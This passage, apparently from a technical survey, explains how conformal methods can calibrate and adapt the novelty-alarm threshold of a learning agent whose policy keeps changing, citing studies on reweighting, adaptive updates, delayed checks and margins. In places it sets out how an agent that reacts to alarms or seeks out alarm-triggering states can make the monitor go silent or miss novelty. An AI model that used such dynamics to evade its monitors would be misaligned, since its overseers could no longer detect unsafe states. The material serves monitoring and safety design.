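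This test was favourable because it had only five variables and a shift whose form logistic regression could match exactly. Barber and colleagues stress that correct coverage depends on knowing the likelihood ratio or approximating it well, and that the ratio is high-dimensional. In the wing experiment, random forests estimated the probability of being new as exactly 1 in about 2% of cases. This gives an infinite weight, so the researchers kept all the probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99. A classifier trained on Rob's images would have the same problem in the loading bay, because it could easily recognise images from there as new. Capping the probability at 0.99 would make the weight finite, but the cap would determine its value, rather than any data about the bay.

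Jin and Candès bound the harm that wrong weights can do. Let γ be the largest factor by which an estimated weight is too high or too low. When the weights come from separate data, their bound for a single test is

false-alarm rate ≤ αγ² / (1 + α(γ² − 1))

If Alice thought the new policy would split its visits evenly between the corridor and the room, when the true split is 40/60, her weights would be 0.56 and 5 instead of 0.44 and 6. Since a constant factor doesn't matter, she can rescale them to minimise the largest error, which gives γ² = 1.5 and a bound of 7.3%. This is tolerable, but when she weights whole episodes, the errors multiply across steps. If each action ratio can be off by 1%, the bound is about 12% for 50 steps and 74% for 200. Alice should therefore record the exact action probabilities when Rob acts instead of reconstructing them later.

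### Weighted p-values for outlier detection

Jin and Candès also apply their p-values to outlier detection, which is closer to Alice's problem than predicting wing noise is. They want to limit the false discovery rate in a batch of test points. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this for ordinary conformal p-values because, roughly, when one p-value is small the others tend to be small too. Jin and Candès show that weights can break this pattern. A p-value can be small because the high calibration scores have low weights, and this may go with larger p-values elsewhere.

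The proposed replacement, weighted conformalized selection, computes a separate cutoff for each test point from recomputed p-values of the other test points. It controls the false discovery rate at any sample size if the weights are correct. The original procedure is guaranteed to do this only in the limit of large calibration sets with bounded weights, but it also kept the false discovery rate within the target in all of the paper's experiments.

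One experiment used simulated data with 1,000 calibration points and 1,000 test points, of which 10% to 50% were outliers. Over 1,000 repetitions, the false discovery rate stayed below its 10% target. Another experiment used a bank's records of 41,188 marketing calls and treated the 4,640 successful calls as outliers. The researchers selected the test data so that older, married, educated and housed people were over-represented, and the method again controlled the false discovery rate.

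In both experiments they knew the weights, because they had created the shift. The simulated shift was also mild. Most weights were within a factor of about two and a half of each other, while those for the side room and the corridor differ by a factor of more than 13. And each test point was an independent record, not an episode whose weight is the product of hundreds of action ratios. The results support using weighted p-values to detect outliers, but the experiments didn't test the conditions that make reweighting hard for an agent.

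### A policy trained on its own calibration data

The weights so far assume that the new policy doesn't depend on the calibration episodes. Alice would violate this assumption if she trained the new policy on those episodes and then reused them to set the threshold. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues call this feedback covariate shift in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (2022). In their main example, a protein engineer trains a model on measured proteins and uses it to propose a new one that should be better. The new protein's distribution depends on the earlier measurements, but the relationship between a protein and its properties has not changed.

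They restore the guarantee by asking, for each old point, what would have happened if it had been the new one. For Rob, the weight of old episode i would be its probability under a hypothetical policy divided by its probability under the old policy. The hypothetical policy is the one Alice would have trained if her data had included the new episode instead of episode i. With 199 calibration episodes, she would have to train 199 hypothetical policies to judge each new episode.

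Fannjiang and colleagues find shortcuts that make the calculation practical for some prediction models, such as ridge regression, but reinforcement learning has no such shortcut in general. Their theorem also requires the training method to ignore the order of the data, whereas an agent that updates its policy during training usually ends up with a different policy if its episodes arrive in a different order.

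Fannjiang and colleagues also describe a solution that takes much less computation. Alice splits the episodes at random, trains the new policy on one part and calibrates on the other. Once training is over, the policy is fixed and independent of the calibration episodes, so the ordinary weights apply. She has less data for each purpose, but she trains only one policy.

### An agent that updates after every episode

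If Rob updates its policy after each episode and all the episodes go into the same log, a single split no longer removes the dependence. Prinster and colleagues deal with this case, multistep feedback covariate shift, by returning to the cards. They condition on the set of n + 1 observed points without their order, and calculate the probability that each point came last:

probability that point i is the new one = (total probability of all orderings in which i comes last) / (total probability of all orderings)

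These probabilities replace the normalised weights in the threshold. The formula follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it holds for any joint distribution that has a density. Under exchangeability every ordering is equally likely, so each point gets probability 1/(n + 1).

Suppose, for example, that Rob goes to either the corridor or the room in each episode. It chooses the room with probability 10% if it has never been there, 50% after one visit and 90% after two. Its log contains one corridor episode and two room episodes, and Alice asks which of the three came last.

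- The corridor episode came last if Rob went to the room twice and then to the corridor, which has probability 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.005. The two room episodes can be in either order, so the total is 0.01.
- A particular room episode came last if Rob went to the corridor, the other room episode and then this one (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.045), or to the other room episode, the corridor and then this one (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025). The total is 0.07 for each room episode.

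Dividing by their sum, 0.15, gives the corridor episode a weight of about 7% and each room episode about 47%. The ordinary method would give each episode a third. The distribution of images within each place appears in every ordering and cancels, as the dynamics did.

The exact calculation is often impractical because it has a term for every ordering of the data, and twenty points have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings. Fewer terms are needed if the first n points are independent draws from one distribution and the learner ignores the order of its data, because then only the later updates matter. With 32 initial points, five updates still require about 52 million terms, and ten require about 5 × 10¹⁵. Prinster and colleagues propose a d-step approximation that keeps only the factors for the d most recent updates. With d = 3, the calculation after ten updates has about 69,000 terms. The exact guarantee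 no longer applies, though a larger d brings the approximation closer to it.

They tested the approximation on protein design, using a library of 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein with measured brightness at a blue and a red wavelength. At each step, they sampled the next protein at random, strongly favouring those a model predicted to be bright. In one experiment, the model was a ridge regression that started with 32 proteins. Over five steps and 1,000 random seeds, the approximation with d = 2 kept coverage at or above the 90% target for both colours. Ordinary conformal prediction and the one-step method of Fannjiang and colleagues both fell below the target. The approximation's intervals were wider than the one-step intervals at the steps where the one-step method fell short.

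A second experiment used a neural network, with 32 proteins for training and 32 for calibration, over ten steps and 500 seeds. Coverage stayed on target with d = 3 and d = 4. But both this method and the one-step method sometimes returned infinite intervals, for the same reason that Alice's alarm can fall silent. In some conditions the upper quartile of the interval widths was infinite, so at least a quarter of the intervals were uninformative. Infinite intervals always contain the true value, so they raise the measured coverage.

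The third set of experiments tested active learning, in which a model selects the data it is most uncertain about. On each of four datasets, the model started with 64 training points and 16 calibration points and made 70 selections, with 350 seeds. A coin toss decided whether each new point went into training or calibration. The approximation with d = 3 maintained the target coverage on all four datasets. Ordinary conformal prediction, the one-step method and adaptive conformal inference (which adjusts its threshold after each error) lost coverage. Prinster and colleagues found that limiting how strongly selection favoured any one point could prevent the infinite intervals.

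These results are good evidence that the correction works when a learner picks one item at a time from a known list, by a known formula. Rob's case is harder in both respects. The probability of an episode is a product over many steps, and each reordering of the log implies a different sequence of policies. To compute the weights, Alice would have to train policies that Rob never had and calculate the probability of old episodes under them. For most agents it is more practical to update the policy in stages. Alice can freeze it between updates and keep some episodes from each stage out of training.

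The proof by Prinster and colleagues also assumes that the novelty score doesn't depend on the order of the data, which is true if Alice trained the detector on separate data. Angelopoulos and colleagues credit Barber and Tibshirani (2025) with extending the permutation approach to algorithms that do depend on the order.

### Predicting what a new policy will achieve

Conformal off-policy prediction, a related line of research, uses data from an old policy to predict the outcomes of a new one before anyone deploys it. The simplest setting is the contextual bandit, in which an agent sees some information, takes a single action and receives a reward. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (Taufiq, Ton and colleagues, 2022) studies this setting. For example, a hospital with records from one treatment policy might want a prediction interval for a particular patient's outcome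 under a different policy.

The hospital wants the interval before it knows which treatment the patient will receive. The new policy changes the distribution of outcomes among patients with the same characteristics, so the shift is not a covariate shift in those characteristics. Each old record should be weighted by the probability of its outcome given the patient's characteristics under the new policy, divided by the same probability under the old policy. This weight equals the average action ratio among old records with the same characteristics and outcome, and it generally has to be estimated.

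Later work extended the idea to sequences of actions. Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2023), in *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, construct intervals for the total reward of an episode. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction* (2023) instead selects a subsample of the old data that is distributed as if it had been collected under the new policy, and applies the ordinary conformal method to it. Subsampling avoids uneven weights but can discard most of the data. If Alice kept each 50-step episode from the 60/40 example with probability proportional to its weight, she would keep about one in 9,100.

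For tasks that continue indefinitely, nobody observes the full return, so *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) combines the rewards from a limited number of steps with a model's estimate of the rest. It uses weighted subsampling of stored experience to make the data approximately exchangeable. Its coverage guarantee allows for errors in both the model and the weights, which makes the guarantee weaker than the one for short episodes with known action probabilities.

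Alice could apply the averaging idea by treating the highest novelty score in an episode as the outcome. The weight of an old episode would then be the average action-ratio product among old episodes with similar scores. Averaging can only make the weights more even, so it increases the effective sample size. But she has to estimate the averages from separate data, and the estimates will be poor if a few rare episodes have most of the weight. For 200-step episodes, the threshold would be finite instead of infinite, but too unreliable to use with confidence.

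All the off-policy methods calibrate predictions of outcomes, as do the methods for proteins and active learning. Only the outlier experiments by Jin and Candès concern novelty, and those used independent records. Setting an agent's novelty alarm by reweighting therefore adapts this work. It requires correct weights and calibration episodes that the alarm has not influenced, all from conditions in which Alice trusts the reward.

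## Adjusting the threshold from feedback during operation

To reweight her calibration data, Alice has to know how the new policy differs from the old one, and over long episodes she runs out of useful data. She could instead adjust the threshold while Rob runs, raising it after each false alarm and lowering it a little after every step without one. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) proposes such a rule. It limits the average error rate regardless of how the data arise, even if the agent reacts to the threshold. But the limit is useful only over long runs, and someone has to check which alarms were false.

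### The update rule

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) keeps Alice's target rate α fixed and adds a working rate, α_t, that changes at every step. The threshold at step t is the ordinary conformal threshold for α_t. After the step, the rule sets

next working rate = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 if step t raised a false alarm and 0 otherwise, and γ is a positive step size. Gibbs and Candès wrote the rule for prediction, where an error means the true value fell outside the predicted range.

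Suppose Alice has 199 calibration scores, α and the first working rate are both 5%, and γ is 0.01. If false alarms occur at steps 1 and 3, the first five steps are as follows.

| Step | Working rate | Calibration scores above the threshold | False alarm | Next working rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00% | 9 | Yes | 4.05% |
| 2 | 4.05% | 7 | No | 4.10% |
| 3 | 4.10% | 7 | Yes | 3.15% |
| 4 | 3.15% | 5 | No | 3.20% |
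| 5 | 3.20% | 5 | No | 3.25% |

A false alarm lowers the working rate by 0.95 percentage points, and any other step raises it by 0.05, so the rate holds steady when one step in twenty is a false alarm. If the working rate drops below 1/(n + 1), which is 0.5% here, the threshold becomes infinite and the alarm can't sound.

### The long-run bound

The limit on false alarms follows from adding up the updates.

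1. If N of the first T steps raise false alarms, the working rate afterwards is α_1 + γ(αT − N), where α_1 is its starting value.
2. The working rate can't fall below −γ. While it is negative no alarm sounds, so it can only rise, and a single false alarm lowers it by less than γ.
3. So α_1 + γ(αT − N) is at least −γ. Rearranging this and dividing by T gives

N/T ≤ α + (α_1 + γ)/(γT)

With Alice's numbers and T = 1,000, the limit is 5% + 0.06/10, or 5.6%.

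None of these steps involves a probability, so the sum is the same even if Rob learns from its data, reacts to alarms or seeks out states that trigger false ones. Each false alarm makes the next one harder to trigger, until no alarm can sound.

Correct alarms count as steps without an error, so they raise the working rate. After 1,900 correct alarms in the loading bay, it would reach 100%. Back in the corridor, the detector would flag everything at first, and the working rate would return to 5% only after at least 100 false alarms. To avoid this, Alice can skip the update after a correct alarm or put a ceiling on the working rate. Neither change weakens the upper limit on false alarms. By the same sum, a ceiling of 10% also limits false alarms to 16% of any 100 consecutive steps (5% + 0.11/1).

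### What the average leaves out

Suppose dust on Rob's camera has pushed every score above all 199 calibration scores. Once the working rate reaches 0.5%, the alarm sounds. The alarm is false, so the working rate drops to −0.45%. After 19 silent steps it is back at 0.5%, and the alarm sounds again. The false-alarm rate is exactly 5%, but the alarm now sounds every 20 steps regardless of what Rob encounters. If he reaches lava during the 19 silent steps, the detector misses it.

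The bound is also weak over short periods. Alice's limit is 11% after 100 steps and 35% after 20. The active-learning tests in which Prinster and colleagues found that ACI lost coverage lasted only 70 selections.

### Checked and unchecked alarms

Alice has to check each alarm to know whether it was false, but she doesn't have to check steps without an alarm, because they can't be false alarms. The rule therefore needs less feedback for a novelty detector than for a prediction method, which usually needs the true answer at every step.

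If Alice saves effort by counting every alarm as an error, the rule limits all alarms instead of only false ones, and the detector comes to accept any novelty that persists. Suppose Rob spends 100 steps in the loading bay, where every score is higher than all the calibration scores. If Alice checks the alarms and finds them correct, the detector flags all 100 steps. If she counts them all as errors, it flags the first five steps and only five more after that, so Rob follows an unchecked reward on the other 90.

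One inspection of the bay could settle all 100 alarms, but checking is harder when the results come late or Alice has time to check only some of them.

### Late and occasional checks

El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, study results that arrive a fixed number of steps late. With a delay of 20 steps, each result corrects the working rate used 20 steps later, which amounts to running 20 separate, interleaved ACI sequences. Each sequence adds its own excess to the bound, so the delay raises Alice's limit after 1,000 steps from 5.6% to 17%. After 10,000 steps, the limit with the delay is 6.2%.

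Alice can get a tighter limit by keeping a single working rate and applying each result as it arrives. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) analyses this approach theoretically, though its experiments don't include longer delays. Up to 20 false alarms can occur before the first correction, so the working rate can drop to about −20γ instead of −γ. The limit after 1,000 steps is then 5% + (0.05 + 0.20)/10, or 7.5%.

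How much a delay matters depends on how long conditions last. El Halabi and Brandt simulated sequences of prediction errors with delays of up to 40 steps. When each error was correlated with the one before, performance depended mainly on the ratio of the delay to the time over which that correlation faded. The ratio explained less when the size of the errors varied in clusters or the process switched between regimes. If Rob stays in the side room for 200 steps at a time, a result that takes ten steps to arrive is still useful, but if Rob stays for only five, the correction comes after Rob has left.

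When Alice can check only some alarms, she can choose them at random and give each one more weight. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) divides each correction by the probability of receiving feedback. If Alice checks each alarm with probability 1/5, every false alarm she finds counts as five. The average correction is then right, and her limit after 1,000 steps is 5% + (0.05 + 0.01 × 5)/10, or 6%. The paper states its bound as if it held in every run, but *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) describes the guarantee for intermittent ACI as holding in expectation. This is the safer reading, since Alice could by bad luck check none of the false alarms.

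Occasional checks also make the threshold jump. A false alarm that counts as five lowers the working rate by 4.95 percentage points, from 5% to almost zero, and the detector then can't raise an alarm for the next nine steps. Alice can reduce the jumps with a smaller γ, but the threshold will then adjust more slowly. She also has to give every alarm some chance of being checked. If she never checks those from the side room, false alarms there will never raise the threshold.

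### Evidence that the agent never collects

If Rob turns back at every alarm, Alice may never learn which alarms were false. A photograph may be enough if she only needs to recognise the place. But if she needs to see whether Rob can cross a wet floor safely, turning back prevents her from finding out.

She then has no good assumption to make about the unresolved alarms. If she counts them as false, the limit on false alarms still holds, but the detector again comes to accept persistent novelty. If she counts them as correct, the detector becomes more sensitive, so Rob turns back more often and collects even less evidence.

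Research on prediction has studied similar gaps in feedback. *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2024) gives the example of a search tool whose user can identify the right document only if the tool has retrieved it. Likewise, Rob sees what happens only in states it does not avoid. The paper's method assumes the data are independent draws from one distribution. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) drops this assumption.

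*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that either makes a prediction or asks for the true answer at each step, and never finds out whether its predictions were right. If it asks at random on a share T^(−1/3) of the steps, where T is the total number of steps, its expected coverage falls short of the chosen level by at most an amount proportional to T^(−1/3). It would ask on one step in ten over 1,000 steps, and on one in a hundred over a million.

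Alice could do the equivalent by sending Rob on past a random sample of alarms under supervision, where this is safe. The guarantee would not carry over, because Skalse and colleagues assume that the sequence of data is fixed in advance, but what Rob sees next depends on whether it went on or turned back. Random supervised entries would still give Alice evidence she could not get otherwise.

### Checking for misses

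Checking alarms reveals nothing about misses, which happen on silent steps. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, report that on one image benchmark, thresholds that passed 95% of familiar images also passed between 60% and 96% of novel ones. (They call these misses false positives, because in their terms a positive is a familiar input.)

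Their system starts by flagging everything. An expert labels every flagged input and a random sample of the unflagged ones. Each novel input in the sample counts for more, to make up for the unflagged ones nobody checked. The system then chooses the highest threshold that it is confident keeps the miss rate below a limit such as 5%. This controls the error that matters most to Alice, but it requires many examples of novelty. With 90% confidence and 1,000 candidate thresholds, their formula requires about 17,500 confirmed novel inputs before anything can pass unflagged. If 5% of Rob's steps were on lava, collecting them would take about 350,000 steps.

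The guarantee also assumes that inputs are independent and that the distributions of familiar and novel inputs stay fixed. A policy update can change both distributions. In *ASAT*, Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025) extend the system to also retrain the novelty score on the novel inputs it finds. They prove control of misses only for stable conditions and expect temporary violations after a shift. Even so, random checks on silent steps are worth some of Alice's time, because they can reveal kinds of novelty that the detector consistently misses.

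### Choosing the step size

A larger γ corrects the threshold faster but makes it fluctuate more. In the side-room example, the new policy raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20%. Restoring 5% requires lowering the working rate to 1.25%, the false-alarm rate that the reweighted threshold gave under the old policy. The new policy's false-alarm rate is four times the working rate at working rates of both 5% and 1.25%. The table uses the same ratio for working rates in between, which is an assumption.

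| γ | Expected false-alarm rate after 50 steps | Extra false alarms before the rate settles | Typical fluctuation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 17.3% | about 38 | 1.0 points |
| 0.005 | 10.5% | about 8 | 2.2 points |
| 0.01 | 6.9% | about 4 | 3.1 points |

Gibbs and Candès set γ to 0.005 in their experiments. Their theory suggests making γ proportional to the square root of the typical change in the ideal working rate from one step to the next, which users don't know in advance. They tested the rule on predictions of stock-market volatility, with a target error rate of 10%. Averaged over windows of 500 trading days, ACI's error rate varied no more than chance would explain, while a fixed method's error rate moved far from the target, for example during the 2008 financial crisis. The predictions did not affect share prices, so the experiment did not test ACI on data shifted by an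 agent's own behaviour.

When the policy does react to the threshold, each can keep changing the other in a cycle. Suppose Rob speeds up when a recent lack of false alarms has raised the working rate to 5%, and slows down when it falls to 3%. At high speed its pictures blur and 30% of steps raise false alarms, compared with 1% at low speed. With γ = 0.01, the working rate takes about 8 fast steps to fall from 5% to 3% and 50 slow steps to climb back. The false-alarm rate averages 5% over the cycle, as intended, but at any given step it is either 30% or 1%. Reducing γ to 0.001 only makes the cycle ten times longer. Alice has to stop Rob's speed from depending on the working rate, or make the dependence much more gradual.

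### Other ways to update the threshold

Several methods choose the step size γ automatically. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) describes ACI as highly sensitive to γ and lists four such alternatives. One is DtACI, a later method by Gibbs and Candès that runs ACI with several step sizes at once and gives more weight to those that have done well recently. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) gives DtACI's default step sizes, which double from 0.001 to 0.128. In a novelty detector, this approach requires extra checks. To judge a version with a lower threshold than the one in use, Alice has to know whether the states that only this version would have flagged were familiar.

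A decaying step size starts large and shrinks over time. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (2024) proves that the threshold then converges to the right value if the data are independent and come from one distribution. With a fixed step size, the method keeps returning to useless extremes, which for Alice would mean flagging everything or nothing. But once the step size has shrunk, the threshold adjusts slowly after a policy update, so she should restart the step-size schedule with each update. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026), which compares fixed and decaying steps in a system for labelling cells, describes decaying steps as a reasonable choice for stability but not better in every case.

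Quantile tracking adjusts the threshold directly instead of going through a working rate:

next threshold = current threshold + η(err_t − α)

The step size η is in the units of the score. A similar long-run bound holds if the scores have an upper limit. The threshold can climb past the old calibration scores until it again separates unusually high scores from ordinary ones, which solves the dusty camera problem. *Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (2025) describes a common refinement that scales η to the range of recent scores.

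*Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (2023) adds two terms from control engineering to quantile tracking. One responds to the accumulated excess of errors, and the other forecasts the next scores. Rob's forecast could learn that scores rise near the side room and raise the threshold before Rob enters. But it could learn the same about the loading bay and miss the novelty there, so Alice should train it only on states she has vetted. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) combines several of these controllers, since different settings respond differently when conditions change.

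### Giving the threshold to the policy

In *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023), Huang, Sharma and colleagues made the conformal quantile an input to an agent's policy. Their quantile was a running bound on prediction errors, not a novelty threshold. On a simulated four-lane motorway with 50 other cars, a neural network predicted how close the nearest car would be three steps later. The actual distance then served as feedback, so no manual checking was needed.

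They compared two ways to use the quantile. The first was to switch from a fast policy to a cautious one when the forecast plus the quantile exceeded a set level. The second was to train a policy by reinforcement learning with the forecast and the quantile among its inputs. All training took place at speeds of 20 to 30 m/s. The table shows the average number of seconds before a collision, out of a maximum of 40.

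| Policy | 20–30 m/s | 20–40 m/s | 20–50 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast policy alone | 33.6 | 19.4 | 13.3 |
| Learned, forecast only | 32.7 | 19.4 | 20.3 |
| Learned, forecast and quantile | 32.2 | 25.0 | 20.1 |
| Switch | 38.7 | 37.8 | 34.9 |

The switch was safest at every speed range, though it drove more slowly, at about 24 to 25 m/s compared with 29 to 34 m/s for the policy that learned to use the quantile. Adding penalties for a large quantile to the reward did not make the learned policy as safe as the switch. Huang and colleagues suggest that the agent never learned how to respond to a large quantile because the quantile was always small in training. If so, Rob would have to meet large quantiles in training before it could learn to respond to them, whereas a fixed rule would not need that training.

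In another test, a four-legged robot switched to a slower speed when it predicted that it would lose track of its position. It generally followed its route more accurately than a version without the quantile, but each route had only three trials.

A guarantee about the agent's actions requires stronger assumptions than a guarantee about false alarms, because driving cautiously doesn't always prevent collisions, whereas a high enough threshold always stops false alarms. *Conformal Decision Theory* (2023) adjusts an agent's decisions directly in response to its losses. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors, Conformal Decision Policies* (2024) applies this theory to groups of agents and states that the controller must be "eventually safe". This means that if the controller stays at a cautious enough setting for some number of steps, its average loss over those steps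 must be acceptably low. The bound on the long-run average loss weakens as the required number of steps increases.

Zhao and colleagues used online conformal intervals to decide when a robot should ask for help. The robot asked whenever its uncertainty passed a set level. In their experiment, a person taught a robot arm to wipe along a line with a sponge. When the person changed from straight strokes to zigzags, the intervals widened and the robot asked for help more often. It asked more often, and learned the new motion faster, than a robot that relied on disagreement among several networks. The person could also step in at random when the robot was confident, which provided some feedback on those steps. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is asymptotic, while robots usually run for a limited time.

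## Limiting or allowing for the next policy change in advance

Online adjustment corrects the threshold only after false alarms have occurred. If Alice decides when Rob's policy changes, she can prepare for the next change before Rob acts on it. This is difficult because the threshold and the policy depend on each other, which Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call a "chicken-and-egg" problem. Rob turns back at alarms or learns to avoid them, so the threshold affects its policy. The policy determines which states Rob visits, and Alice computes the next threshold from those visits.

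Suppose a higher threshold lets Rob into more cluttered places, so that each unit of threshold raises the 95th percentile of its scores by half a unit, and a threshold of 1 leads to data whose 95th percentile is exactly 1. If Alice starts at 0.6 and recalibrates after every policy update, her next thresholds are 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and so on. They approach 1, but each is too low for the policy it produces, so the false-alarm rate is above 5% in every round. If each unit of threshold raised the percentile by one and a half units, recalibrating would make things worse by moving the threshold further from 1 each time, for example from 1.1 to 1.15 and then to 1.225.

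Alice can break the circular dependency by adding a margin to the threshold, by calibrating once the process has settled, or by limiting how far the policy moves. Researchers have developed a method for each, but not for novelty alarms, so each needs some adapting. A wider margin may also stop being the cautious choice. It keeps a car further from a pedestrian, but on a novelty threshold it means fewer false alarms and more misses.

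### Adding a margin to the threshold

In the method of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, a car commits to a plan before each run, and a fixed model predicts the pedestrian's path. The score of a run is the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions at any moment. Calibration turns these scores into a radius, and the car must keep clear of every path within that radius of the prediction. A plan that passes closer may make the pedestrian step further aside, so a radius large enough for the last plan can be too small for the next.

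The method repeats three steps in every round.

1. The car carries out its current plan many times, and the scores give a conformal quantile, q.
2. The researchers bound how far the next plan can shift the pedestrian's path. They assume that a small change in the car's position or controls changes the pedestrian's next position at most in proportion. Chaining this over all the steps gives a limit on the shift.
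3. They add the limit to q, and the sum is the radius for the next plan.

This works because, if the same pedestrian with the same intentions faced both plans, the score under the new plan could exceed the score under the old one by at most the margin. So if 90% of the old scores are at or below q, at least 90% of the new ones are at or below q plus the margin. This method accounts for the possible effect of the policy change by raising the threshold and leaves the false-alarm rate unchanged, whereas the total variation bound adds that effect to the rate.

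The circularity returns in step 3, because the margin depends on the next plan, which depends on the radius being calculated. A computer can solve this by trying different radii, working out the plan for each, and keeping the smallest radius that covers its own margin. A faster way uses a single number, κ (kappa), which limits how far the scores can move when the radius changes by one unit. If r is the current radius, the new one, r′, must satisfy

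r′ ≥ q + κ × |r′ − r|

The smallest solution is

r′ = (q + κr) / (1 + κ) if q ≤ r

r′ = (q − κr) / (1 − κ) if q > r

With r = 2, q = 1 and κ = 0.2, the new radius is 1.4/1.2, or about 1.17. Shrinking the radius by 0.83 can move the scores by up to 0.2 × 0.83 = 0.17, so the new radius is 0.17 above q to allow for that shift. If the new data had instead given q = 3, the radius would have to grow to (3 − 0.4)/0.8 = 3.25, which is above q because increasing the radius can also move the scores.

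| κ | New radius if r = 2 and q = 1 | New radius if r = 2 and q = 3 | Limit on the remaining distance to the stable radius after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.09 | 3.11 | 22% |
| 0.2 | 1.17 | 3.25 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 1.23 | 3.43 | 86% |
| 0.6 | 1.38 | 4.5 | 300% |
| 0.9 | 1.47 | 12 | 1,800% |

If κ is 1 or more, a radius that has to grow can never become large enough, because each unit of growth requires at least one more unit of margin. The update rule therefore requires κ below 1. The proof that the radius also settles down requires κ below 1/3. The last column of the table gives 2κ/(1 − κ), which is the largest share of the distance to the stable radius that can remain after a round, ignoring sampling error. This share is below 100% only when κ is below 1/3. Above that, the radius may still settle, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

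Sampling error matters more as κ approaches 1/3. In the long run, the radius can differ from its stable value by up to 1/(1 − 3κ) times the error in q, which is 2.5 times the error at κ = 0.2 and ten times at κ = 0.3.

The guarantee applies to each round separately. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration runs, the pedestrian stays within the radius in at least a fraction 1 − α of new runs. To achieve this, the researchers lower α by √(ln(1/δ)/2n) before computing the quantile from n runs. The correction is simple, but for a 5% error rate with 95% confidence it needs 600 runs per round to give a finite threshold, whereas the binomial rule that Alice used for a fixed policy needs 59. The chance of at least one unlucky calibration set also grows with the number of rounds. If the risk were 5% in every round, that chance would be about 64% over 20 rounds.

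### Tests with a pedestrian and with drones

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues first tested the method in a simulation where a pedestrian moves away from an approaching car. They deliberately left this reaction out of the model that predicts the pedestrian's path. Each round had 1,000 runs, and the target was for 90% of paths to stay within the radius. The radius shrank from its conservative starting value to about 0.78 and stayed there. The car's plans improved, and coverage remained on target.

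The rules that left out part of the correction did much worse. When the researchers recalibrated every round but added no margin, coverage fell to almost zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the radius had settled. Coverage probably fell because the first plan kept so far from the pedestrian that there was little reaction to measure, and the next plan came much closer. Two other rules, with radii of about 0.54, kept the quantile from their first calibration, and their coverage also fell to almost zero. For a novelty alarm, coverage near zero would mean a false alarm in nearly every familiar episode.

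The second simulation had one drone flying among five others, with 200 calibration runs per round and κ set to 0.6. The first calibration gave a quantile of about 1.31 m, so the update reduced the radius from 8 m to 3.82 m. By the fifth round the radius was about 1 m. It settled even though κ was well above 1/3, so the condition on κ is sufficient but not necessary. Coverage stayed above 90%, and the drone's reward for progress towards its goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.68.

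This simulation was a weak test of the margin, because no drones collided under any of the four rules the researchers compared, including the uncorrected ones. They explain that the other drones had learned to avoid collisions among neighbours that also avoided them, so a change in one drone's policy hardly affected the others. The margin matters when the surroundings react strongly, as the pedestrian did.

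The way the researchers combined the five drones also leaves a gap. They calibrated a radius for each and used the largest. This limits the chance that any particular drone leaves its region to 10%, but the chance that at least one does could in theory be as high as 50%. They could have kept that chance to 10% by calibrating on the largest error among all five drones in each run.

### A margin for novelty scores

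For Alice, the radius is the alarm threshold, and a run's score is the highest novelty score in an episode. If she knows the next policy can raise this score by at most 0.17, she can add 0.17 to the threshold before the update and keep the same false-alarm limit, but the 0.17 bound is hard to justify.

The margin depends on the detector as well as on Rob. The distance to the nearest training example is a convenient score because it never changes by more than the state does, but a neural network's reconstruction error can jump between two images that look almost the same. Rob's dynamics may also contain jumps. A slight change in steering at the door to the side room can decide whether Rob goes in, and the margin would then have to cover the whole difference between a corridor score and a room score. A margin therefore suits small, continuous changes, such as a slightly higher speed. The total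 variation bound is more useful if the update only makes Rob turn into the room a little more often.

Even if neither the agent nor its surroundings amplify disturbances, the factor that Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so an episode twice as long needs about four times the margin. They also allow users to estimate the factor from data, but an estimate that is too low removes the guarantee. Their analysis is for a plan fixed in advance, whereas Rob reacts to what it sees, so an early difference between two policies can cause further differences in its later actions.

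The largest change in adapting the car's method to Alice's alarm is the effect of too large a margin. The car only loses some efficiency if its radius is too large. If Alice's threshold is 1.17 when 1 would have been enough, she misses any lava that scores in between. She also can't copy the original method's cautious start, a radius large enough for any plan, because an equally cautious threshold would be so high that the alarm never sounded. She can instead start with a policy that doesn't respond to alarms and calibrate an ordinary threshold for it.

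### Calibrating at a stable point

Mahrous and Di Pietro study performative prediction, in which using a predictor changes the data it predicts. They consider a designer who keeps retraining until retraining no longer changes the predictor. The predictor is then performatively stable, meaning that it is the best one for the data its own use produces. They ask when a conformal guarantee can hold at this stable point, also called the performative equilibrium. In the example with Rob's thresholds, the stable point was 1.

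A sensitivity, L, measures the strength of the feedback. If two predictors are a distance d apart, the total variation distance between the data distributions they lead to is at most L × d. In the paper's lending example, L is the effect of a loan on the chance of default multiplied by the highest density of applicants at any credit score. If a loan changes the chance of default by 20 percentage points and the highest density is 3, L is 0.6.

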